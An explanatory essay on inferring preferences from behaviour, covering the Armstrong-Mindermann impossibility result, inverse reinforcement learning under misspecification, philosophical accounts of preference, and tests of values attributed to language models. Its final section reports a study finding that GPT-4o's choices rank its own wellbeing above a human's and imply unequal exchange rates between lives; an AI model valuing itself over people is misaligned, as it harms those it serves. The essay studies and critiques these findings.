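The greedy explanation is revealed preference with no allowance for mistakes. It seems sensible at the canteen, but it covers everything Nora does, which makes it absurd. If she misses her train, it implies that she wanted to miss it, and if she trips on the stairs, that she wanted to trip.

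Watching Nora in more situations won't eliminate the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann build each pair from her behaviour in every situation, so it predicts everything she will ever do.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not exclude the degenerate pairs, even though those pairs look contrived.

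They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nora's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long, and that a simple extra instruction takes 100 bits. (Both figures are invented.) The argument then has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate Nora's behaviour, with one extra instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, or this would give a program for her behaviour shorter than the shortest one.
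2. To build the fixed-habit pair, start with the program for her behaviour, add an instruction to ignore the rewards, and set all the rewards to zero. This takes about 1,000,200 bits. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs take only a little more.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few hundred bits of the shortest pair possible.

A similar argument covers reversed preferences. Suppose we take any sensible pair of planner and rewards, change the sign of every reward, and have the planner change the signs back before it starts. Nora then hates everything she seemed to like and systematically fails to avoid it. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

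Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language in which the extra instructions are short. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair, which matches our judgements about what Nora wants and where she goes wrong, is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones.

One of their arguments is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. For the students who offered more for a keyboard after thinking of a high number, the pair must specify how far the number distorted each offer. Some of this detail is in the students' behaviour, such as how much the offers rise with the number. But their behaviour doesn't show which offer, if any, was undistorted, so that has to be added.

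Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their own minds about which choice between gambles is rational. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever drew the line between Nora's goals and her errors. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for drawing this line and have not found one.

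These arguments are plausible, but someone could reply that the shortest program for Nora's behaviour might well be organised around goals and plans, because that is how people work. The sensible pair would then be barely longer than that program. Even so, the proved results imply that no pair can be much shorter than the degenerate pairs, so the sensible pair would have little or no advantage over them. It would also be about as long as its own reversal. Applying Bayes' rule to Nora's behaviour would not help to choose between these pairs, because they all predict it perfectly and so have the same likelihood.

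Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting the complexity of the rewards alone favours the fixed habit, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures, such as one in which Nora acts from habit in half of all situations and greedily in the rest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still doesn't exclude the fixed habit.

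### Where the argument could fail

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair, making that pair by far the simplest explanation of Nora's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But the designer would have to know the sensible pair already. A language that only made human ideas about goals and mistakes easy to express would favour the sensible pair less directly, but it would still add an assumption that the observer did not get from Nora's behaviour.

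Their argument also assumes that behaviour is all the observer has. In an appendix, they describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the tens.

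An observer who could read Alice's program might be able to tell which it was. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. This works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A program's labels could be misleading, and a brain has none, so the observer has to work out what the internal parts represent before inferring a goal from them.

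A commenter called Veedrac raised a related objection. Simplicity may not distinguish two mathematical functions with opposite signs, but a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes might still differ from one who incompetently pursues bad outcomes. Armstrong replied in a blog post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that a person's preferences are an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the person. People interpret each other using the same evolved capacity for empathy, so they mostly agree, and their shared interpretation feels like a fact. In Armstrong's view, an AI system without that capacity could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

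A critic in the comments on the post compared preferences to temperature. A thermometer's scale can run in either direction, and neither direction is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. The critic argued that, in the same way, anyone who thinks he would rather live in agony than be happy is mistaken about a fact, no matter how many utility functions fit his behaviour.

The comparison is a good reason not to conclude that people have no real preferences just because an observer can't identify them, but it doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough to infer those preferences. If Veedrac's two people are physically identical, they differ only in how somebody describes them. If they are physically different, the observer has to look inside them or know something about how feelings relate to brains to find out. A thermometer is useful because people could already tell hot from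 cold in other ways when they chose its scale.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

In practice, observers avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner, usually the logit rule. No such assumption is exactly right for people, so it matters how much a small error in the assumed planner distorts the inferred preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect of a wrong assumption about how an agent chooses depends on the assumption and on what the observer wants to know. If she assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, they can't guarantee the result for an agent that departs from this in any way. If she instead assumes the logit rule and only needs a reward function with the same best plan as the true one, she will get one for any agent that has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the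 best ones, even if its mistakes follow a different pattern from the one she assumed. If she needs the correct ranking of all plans, she can be wrong only about the scale of the noise.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under either assumption, even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a very wrong reward function. Suppose the observer of the woman at the corner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and considers a reward function that includes the loan, with an extra 900 for stepping into the street and a penalty of 1,000 for the next step. At 0.9 these cancel, so the function fits her walk as well as one without the loan. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, the penalty is worth only 890 at the corner, which leaves a gain of 10. An assistant that used this reward function with the correct discount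 factor would walk down the street for that gain, even if the café and the restaurant were worth only 1 and 2.

The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead, and it can also arise if she misjudges the behaviour itself. For example, a guest who prefers tea to coffee by a hundredth of a noise unit takes tea 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by the same amount takes tea 49.75% of the time. An observer whose estimate of how often a guest takes tea is off by half a percentage point could mistake one guest for the other.

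These are worst cases. A sensible program would probably not add a loan of 900, and a guest who hardly cares loses little if she gets the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it penalizes reversing a weak preference as much as reversing a strong one. This is partly justified, because choice rates alone don't distinguish a weak preference from carelessness. Skalse and Abate also note that their results might not hold if the observer could narrow down the possible reward functions in advance without excluding the true one.

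Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also found a worst case in which a tiny change to a person's behaviour produces an enormous error in the inferred reward. But to construct it, they had to change the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

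Hong and colleagues then proved that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person. The main condition is roughly that once increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive again. This usually sounds reasonable, but they give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

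In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the observer's model of a person's behaviour made the inferences only modestly less accurate. In one test, ten people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed it into the observer's model. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position, with no sudden failures.

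Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be small even when the functions rank all plans in opposite order. They also object to the assumption that one reward function fits best, since usually many fit equally well. The landing game avoids both problems because the observer already knows that the player wants to land on the pad and only has to infer one number. So the experiments support using imperfect models when the observer knows what kind of goal to look for, but they don't show that she could discover an unfamiliar goal this way.

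Knowing which bias a person has also seems to matter more than knowing exactly how strong it is. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the logit rule for people who were irrational in other ways, such as being shortsighted, made the inferences much worse. The results were often much better when the right kind of irrationality was assumed, even if the assumed strength was wrong.

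### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn the planner from examples instead of choosing a bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 simulated agents that moved around small grids where some squares had rewards. One agent was optimal. Others were shortsighted, gave in to temptation, or underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping. Each agent had a second version that also made random errors.

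They trained a neural network to act as the planner and used it to infer the rewards. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In another, they had no known rewards, so they started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. In a third, they adjusted both without known rewards or that initial training.

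The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much real reward a perfect planner would earn by following it. They also tested how well each program predicted an agent's moves when the walls of the grid changed.

| What the program started with | Share of possible reward, average of all agents | Correct predictions for the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
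| Assumption that the agent follows the logit rule | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no help | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The program with no help predicted the agent's actions best, but it inferred the worst reward function, which was almost useless. It could explain the agent's behaviour with any combination of rewards and planner that fitted, and a combination that predicts well need not be the right one.

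All five programs used a neural network to plan, which introduces errors. For the optimal agent, the program recovered 98.1% of the possible reward with an exact planning method, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. This holds for most of the agents that made no random errors. But the exact method assumed near-perfect play, and it recovered less than 10% of the possible reward for two of the agents that made random errors.

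### Assumptions and evidence that help

Shah and colleagues' results suggest that knowing some of an agent's goals makes it much easier to infer the others. If an observer knows that Nora wants to catch her train, and sees her leave home too late every morning, he can infer that she underestimates how long things take. When she later misses a deadline, he has a reason to blame the same bias rather than a secret wish to miss it. This assumes that Nora plans her work the way she plans her mornings, but Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks. The observer also needs some reason besides her behaviour to believe that she wants to catch the train.

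*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) applies the idea to simulated robot tasks, using examples labelled with the correct rewards. The program learned to infer where a demonstrator wanted an object to go from gestures towards the spot, although the demonstrator never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for getting close to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the demonstrator scored zero or less. The method sometimes failed when the labelled examples didn't cover every situation the robot might encounter. The robot could then find situations where the inferred reward was wrongly high.

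An observer can also change the planner in a known way while the goal stays the same. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person to give more demonstrations while paying attention to something they neglected in the first ones. It then assumes that the person had the same rewards both times but attended to different things. A person might carry a cup close to a laptop at first, then keep it well away once the robot mentions the laptop. The robot can infer that the person cared about the laptop all along but had overlooked it, because someone who didn't care about it would have no reason to change course.

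Asking Nora whether she wants the cake does not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour, and each of the degenerate pairs can explain it as easily as her lunch. If she says she would rather have the fruit, the greedy explanation is that she said so because saying it was rewarding. Most people would take her answer as good evidence of temptation, but that inference requires assuming that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it.

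## Whether a fitted utility function describes the agent's own values

Suppose an observer has settled on one utility function for Nora, and it predicts what she takes at the canteen every day. The function may describe something she wants, or it may only be a convenient summary of her lunches. Philosophers disagree about what would make it one rather than the other, because they disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern in an agent's choices. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps cause those choices. Interpretivists hold that an agent has a preference if the best way to make sense of the agent is to treat it as having one.

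### Three accounts of what a preference is

The behaviourists in this debate are making a claim about economics. As Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out, an economist of this kind can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what everyone else means. At work, she uses "prefers" as a technical term. Her argument has three premises:

1. Economists' main evidence about preferences is what people choose.
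2. Economists want results that apply to any agent with the right pattern of choices, whatever process produces it.
3. A theory should not assume more about an agent's inner workings than it needs.

She concludes that "Nora prefers cake to fruit" should mean only that Nora would choose cake over fruit in certain circumstances, which would remove the need to infer a hidden state from the choice.

Mentalists start from two different premises:

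1. The same preference leads to different choices when the agent's beliefs differ.
2. Economists explain choices by citing preferences, and a choice cannot explain itself.

Mentalists conclude that a preference is separate from choices and combines with beliefs to produce them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists accept as real although nobody can observe them directly. For Hausman, a preference is a person's ranking of two options in light of everything she considers relevant. Sen is also a mentalist, since he thinks the difference between motives such as sympathy and commitment matters even when they lead to the same choice.

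Interpretivism comes from the philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out from scratch what a stranger believes, wants and means. He answered that she has to assume the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right about the world. Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine Karl's beliefs and desires. The argument can be put like this:

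1. To treat something as having beliefs and desires is to assume that it is roughly rational and will do what gets it what it wants, given what it believes.
2. For some things, predictions made this way succeed where no other practical method would.
3. Nothing more has to be true of a thing for it to have beliefs and desires.

Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict human behaviour only by calculating the motion of every particle. Mrs Gardner's husband tells her on the phone that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, so the human's success looks like magic to it. Dennett concludes that the human has noticed a real pattern, visible only to someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires.

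The third premise is the controversial one. Interpretivists also have to assume that the agent is rational, because the same behaviour could come from an agent that has the opposite preferences and always fails to satisfy them.

### Whether patterns in choice are enough

The first of two standard objections to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck repeats an example of Thoma's in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer has to know about the false belief to infer Sam's preference, as with Romeo's poison, so it is hard to see how preferences could simply *be* choices.

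The other objection is that behaviourism makes explanations circular. If preferring the falafel just means choosing it, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it.

Christopher Clarke has defended the behaviourist's use of "preference" as a technical term that need not be related to belief in the way the everyday word is. A behaviourist could then treat Sam's false belief as one of the circumstances of his choice. Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to remove.

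Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, in which beliefs may enter the description of the options but preferences remain patterns in choice. On Beck's account of her proposal, the description must agree with what the agent believes and include any feature that would change his choice if he thought it was present or absent. The observer would therefore describe Sam as choosing "a spoonful of avocado cream", and could leave out the colour of the spoon if it makes no difference to him.

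Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice only if it matters to that person. An observer therefore has to learn what motivates the agent to decide which features to include, so Beck thinks Thoma is using information about preferences without calling it that. This reply is only partly convincing, because the observer could find out whether the spoon matters by changing it and watching what Sam chooses, without a theory of his motives. But she would still need to know what Sam believed each time, and she could not learn that from his choices alone.

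Vredenburgh offers two replies to the charge of circularity. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) argues that an explanation can work by unifying many facts instead of citing a cause. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) goes further and argues that a preference can be a cause even if it is only a disposition to choose.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if the share of its neighbours from its own group reaches a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty place where it does. If the groups are about the same size and have the same threshold, the neighbourhoods become segregated when the threshold is above one third and stay mixed when it is below. The threshold is only a rule for when to move, but it helps to explain the pattern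 because changing it changes the pattern.

The result is also the same whatever each animal's reason for following the rule. One may dislike the other group, while another may be happy in a mixed area as long as it has some company of its own kind. Vredenburgh thinks the disposition is the better explanation in such cases, because a list of motives would add irrelevant details.

Beck considered a different version of the causal defence, in which one choice causes another. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin toss that could win her coffee over one that could win her tea. Expected utility theory links these two preferences. If preferences are choices, the first choice would have to cause the second. But if somebody pushed her hand towards the tea without changing anything in her head, she would still choose the coin toss for coffee, so the two choices must have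 a common cause.

This is a good argument against identifying a preference with a choice, but it is weaker against identifying it with a disposition to choose, because pushing the woman's hand does not change what she is disposed to choose. The difficulty for Vredenburgh is that a disposition with a causal basis inside the agent looks much like a mental state as functionalists define it, by its causes and effects. She answers that functionalism ascribes minds to things that do not seem to have them, and that some dispositions have their basis partly in the environment. She borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose path across a beach is complicated because the beach is, so that an observer would be mistaken to attribute every turn to the ant's tastes.

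Vredenburgh also concedes that a psychological explanation is often better for one person's choice of a particular option. This matters because a claim about an agent's own values concerns a single agent. Guala gives the example of Tony and Vince, who both refuse to contribute to a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to pay and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would refuse no matter what his neighbours did. A utility function fitted to their refusals would be the same for both. Beck argues that Tony's regret is evidence of what his preference depends on, and that behaviourists cannot easily explain why the regret is relevant.

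Mentalism has its own problem, because people's attitudes may be less detailed than a single ranking requires. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next day to stay calm before an important meeting. A single ranking fits both choices only if the options are as detailed as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that people have attitudes this detailed, since on the first day the woman just fancies coffee and does not think about meetings.

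Beck replies that her preference could be the whole mechanism that produces both choices, including the parts she is unaware of. Preferences can then still cause choices, but they are less closely tied to values, because the mechanism might include a habit of taking whatever is nearest, which she would not recognise as something she cares about.

### A thermostat, an actor and a hope

A thermostat reliably turns the heating on below 20 degrees. A behaviourist who counts any reliable rule of this kind as a preference has to say that the thermostat prefers 20 degrees, unless she adds a separate test for agency. Hausman's kind of mentalist would say that it has no preference because it evaluates nothing. A functionalist needs a further argument to deny it a preference, because the thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches on the heating. She could argue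 that a preference has to combine with many beliefs to produce many kinds of action, whereas the strip does only one thing. Dennett treats the thermostat as the simplest artefact that we can sensibly describe as having a goal.

A utility function can predict an agent's choices without describing the agent's own values. An actor who plays Romeo drinks from the vial every night. An observer who saw only the last act could fit a utility function that ranks death above life without Juliet. It would predict every performance, but it would describe Romeo's values instead of the actor's. Each account can avoid this mistake. A behaviourist can describe the option as the actor understands it, as drinking coloured water in a play. An interpretivist can include the actor's behaviour outside the theatre, such as looking both ways before crossing the road, which suggests that he wants to live. A mentalist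 can say that he drinks because he wants to perform the part.

These answers differ if the actor never leaves the stage. An interpretivist who relied on behaviour would then have little reason to attribute the actor's wishes to him rather than Romeo's. Lewis's version of interpretivism provides more grounds for choosing between them, because it uses all the physical facts about a person, including those about his brain. A mentalist would say that the actor has his own wishes even if no observer could discover them.

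A grandmother might hope that her grandson will visit of his own accord. Nobody can offer her this option, because a visit that she had chosen would not be the visit she hopes for. A behaviourist who appeals to what she *would* choose therefore gets the wrong answer. Behaviourists and interpretivists can both look for indirect signs, such as her keeping Sundays free, and interpretivists can also use what she says and how she looks when the phone rings. But if she hides her hope completely and never acts on it, only a mentalist can still attribute it to her, by appealing to her internal states. This is the best of these cases for mentalism, since people do keep some hopes to themselves.

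### Calculating whether something is an agent

Interpretivism suggests that an observer could decide whether something is an agent by comparing how well different descriptions predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. A "device" hypothesis lists a response to each input. An "agent" hypothesis specifies a goal, and the observer works out which actions would best achieve it. With an even prior between the two kinds of hypothesis,

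*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device),

where *M*_agent is the likelihood of the behaviour averaged over all the agent hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and *M*_device is the same average for devices.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. The odds in the table follow from the reported likelihoods.

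| What the triangle does | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
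| The same path as in the row above | Device, if goals cannot change | 1 trillion to 1 |

The clumsy route is strong evidence for an agent because simple reactions would be unlikely to lead to a balloon that was hard to reach. The random moves give a posterior of 92% for a device, although neither hypothesis predicts them well. The result can depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. In the last two rows, the same path is overwhelming evidence for an agent under one set of assumptions and for a device under the other.

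The prior causes a deeper problem. For a general version of the method, Orseau and colleagues consider halving a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit in its description. But a program for a device can include a goal and a general-purpose planner, so it can reproduce anything an agent does. If the planner adds 100 bits to the description, the odds in favour of an agent cannot rise above about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, however long the observer watches.

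A prior that also penalises slow computation weakens this limit. However, the agent hypotheses are not penalised for the computation that planning requires, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. Behaviour does not determine how large this correction should be, so the observer has to decide how readily to classify something as an agent.

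The method also does not show whose goal it has found. In the experiment, a person could steer the triangle along any path. If she steered it to the magenta balloon, the calculation would classify the triangle as an agent, even though the goal was hers. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects the method to Dennett. It notes that the method's creators tried it only on small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

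### Utility functions for physical objects

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, describes a world of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, without specifying which things are agents. A "structure" is any pattern of cells at a given time. To define the total welfare of everything that has preferences, he needs a way to ascribe utility functions to structures. He uses Bayes' rule, with each utility function *u* as a hypothesis and the structure as the data.

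The likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this structure. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 structures could fill a certain space and ten of them keep their surroundings at a steady temperature. Someone who wanted a steady temperature would choose one of those ten at random, so each has a likelihood of 0.1. Someone who didn't care what happened would be equally likely to choose any of the 1,000, so each has a likelihood of 0.001. If an observer considers only these two hypotheses and gives them equal priors, the posterior that one of the ten structures "wants" a steady temperature is 0.99. If she gives that goal a prior of 0.01, the posterior is only 0.50.

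The calculation also handles goals that almost anything would serve. Disorder tends to increase no matter which structures are present, so someone who wanted more disorder would have no reason to choose one structure over another, and the structure is therefore not evidence of that goal. Objects such as rocks should get a high posterior probability of indifference, and so have no effect on total welfare.

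Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours simple utility functions but accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective. He also denies that there is a utility function for the calculation to discover, because the structure is all that exists, so the observer's uncertainty is not about a hidden fact. An object's welfare is the average over the possible utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

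Because this method starts from an object's physical make-up, it could in principle detect the grandmother's hidden hope. But it treats an object's goal as the goal of a being who might have chosen that object, which implies that a mousetrap wants to catch mice. Most people would say that this purpose belongs to whoever set the trap. Oesterheld can reply that there is no further fact about the trap that he could get wrong, but this reply will satisfy only people who already accept interpretivism.

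### A language model playing a character

Suppose a user asks a language model to play a greedy landlord and then gives it choices between higher rent and the tenants' comfort. The model picks higher rent every time, and a utility function fits its answers perfectly. The case resembles the actor's, but it is less clear what would count as the model's behavior outside a role.

A behaviourist can correctly say that the model is disposed to choose the rent when the prompt describes a greedy landlord. But that preference is a property of the model and the prompt together, much as an ant's path across a beach depends partly on the shape of the sand.

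An interpretivist has to decide whether to interpret one conversation or many. Within the conversation, treating the landlord as an agent predicts the answers well. Across many conversations, a better prediction might be that the model will answer as whatever character the prompt describes, which involves no preference about rent. If the observer instead assumes that the model's goal changes with every prompt, she can find a goal behind almost any set of answers, as in the experiment with the triangle.

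A mentalist would ask which internal state produced the answer. The model might represent what a greedy landlord would say without having any state that ranks rent above comfort in other settings. Removing the prompt would not show whether the answers reflect the model's own values either, because developers usually train models to answer as a helpful assistant, and that assistant may be the model's own point of view or another character.

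The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed looking at behaviour and internal mechanisms together. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. One goal, which he calls "thought logging", is to record a system's relevant attitudes over time. In the landlord example, a researcher who found the concept of rent inside the model would still need to tell whether the model wants higher rent, believes that the landlord wants it, or is merely processing the word.

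Some of a model's answers may not express any attitude worth recording. On a charitable reading, a model that always picks the first option could count as an agent that values whichever option is listed first. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare such puzzles with those that social scientists face when people in another culture seem to behave strangely. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, partly because these help to show when a non-rational explanation is better. For the model that always picks the first option, habit is a better explanation than a value because it predicts the same answers without assuming that the options matter to the model.

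### Four checks on a fitted utility function

On all three accounts, a fitted utility function should predict choices that the observer did not use to fit it, but they weigh this test differently. For a behaviourist, it is nearly all that matters. An interpretivist also wants the function to do better than a simple mechanical rule. For a mentalist, successful prediction is only evidence of what causes the choices. A function fitted to Romeo's choices would predict them for as long as the play ran, whether or not the actor shared Romeo's values.

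The observer can also reword the options or change their order. If the agent's ranking changes, a behaviourist can say that its preferences hold only for a particular wording or order. An interpretivist may conclude that a habit explains the answers better, and a mentalist may suspect that the words triggered the choice. But on all three accounts, the change weakens any claim to have found a value, because a value has to be reasonably stable across situations.

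A character's preferences may stay the same under every rewording and still not influence anything else the agent does, so it makes sense to check whether the function predicts behaviour outside the test. For example, if a model chooses the tenants' comfort in a questionnaire, we can check whether it also writes a fairer lease for a landlord. Mentalists and interpretivists should give this check a lot of weight, but a behaviourist can reply that writing a lease is a different choice in different circumstances. Failing the check is not conclusive, since the grandmother's hope may be real and still have no effect on what she does.

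Mentalists put the most weight on finding an internal state that causes the choices. The best evidence would come from changing that state and checking whether the choices change as the function predicts. This is rarely possible with people, but researchers who have a language model's weights can alter its internal numbers directly. Behaviourists do not require such a state, and Dennett would allow systems that work very differently inside to have the same preference. Even for a mentalist, passing this check is not enough. A thermostat passes it, because bending its metal strip changes the temperature at which the heating comes on, but the strip has no influence on anything else.

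## Testing the values attributed to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that language models have developed their own value systems, including some that their developers never intended. As evidence, they fitted utility functions to a large set of the models' choices between pairs of events, so the four checks apply: whether a function predicts new choices, still holds when the questions are reworded, predicts behaviour outside the test, and corresponds to an internal state that causes the choices.

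### Ranking 500 outcomes

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Each prompt contained two of these descriptions and the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They tested 18 models with public weights and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o.

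There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about repeatedly. A program therefore started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a utility function. It then picked more pairs whose estimated utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. The program used Thurstone's random utility model, but let the amount of noise differ between outcomes. If a language model's answers about an outcome are erratic, that outcome gets a lot of noise, which keeps its predicted choice rates close to 50%.

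Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measure stated preferences. If a model chooses a kayak, nobody receives one, and the model couldn't use it. The "you" in the questions is also ambiguous. A model that ranks a furnished apartment in New York above a job as a fry cook may be answering for itself or for the kind of person who usually gets such offers.

### How well the rankings predict new choices

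The answers of the most capable models fit a single ranking well. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' choices formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Random choices between the outcomes in each pair would form one 25% of the time. Utility functions also predicted choices more accurately for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

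In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used four narrower lists of outcomes. One was about saving the lives of people of different religions, one about saving people of different nationalities, one about saving animals of different species, and one about political policies. The fitted functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model on every list.

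Mazeika and colleagues also compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer for more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by the chances the model gave them.

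These results are good evidence that the models' answers follow a ranking, but they don't show what the ranking is based on. A model that scored each event by how much people usually welcome it would rarely choose in cycles, and its scores might extend to gambles in the same way.

### How small preferences become extreme exchange rates

The best-known results are "exchange rates" between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist's. They also report that its choices ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

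GPT-4o never stated these rates. The researchers calculated them from its choices between different quantities, such as different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving *N* lives:

*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln(*N*) + *b*_X.

Since ln(1) is 0, *b* is the utility of saving one life. The slope *a* determines how much the utility rises as the number of lives grows. If Japan and the United States have the same slope, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is

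*N* = exp((*b*_Japan − *b*_US) / *a*).

If the slopes differ, converting Japanese lives into American ones gives a different rate from converting in the other direction, so Mazeika and colleagues combine the two rates.

The formula divides by the slope and then takes an exponential, so a small difference between countries can produce a huge rate. The table shows this for an invented model. In every row, the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 60% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.25 if the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. Only the slope changes.

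| Slope *a* | How often the model picks ten lives over one in the same country | American lives worth one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 12 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 270,000 |
| 0.005 | 50.5% | 5 × 10²¹ |

The model's preference between the countries is equally weak in every row. The rate becomes extreme because the number of people saved has less and less effect on the model's choices. A rate of ten to one could therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it slightly favours one country and hardly responds to the number of people saved.

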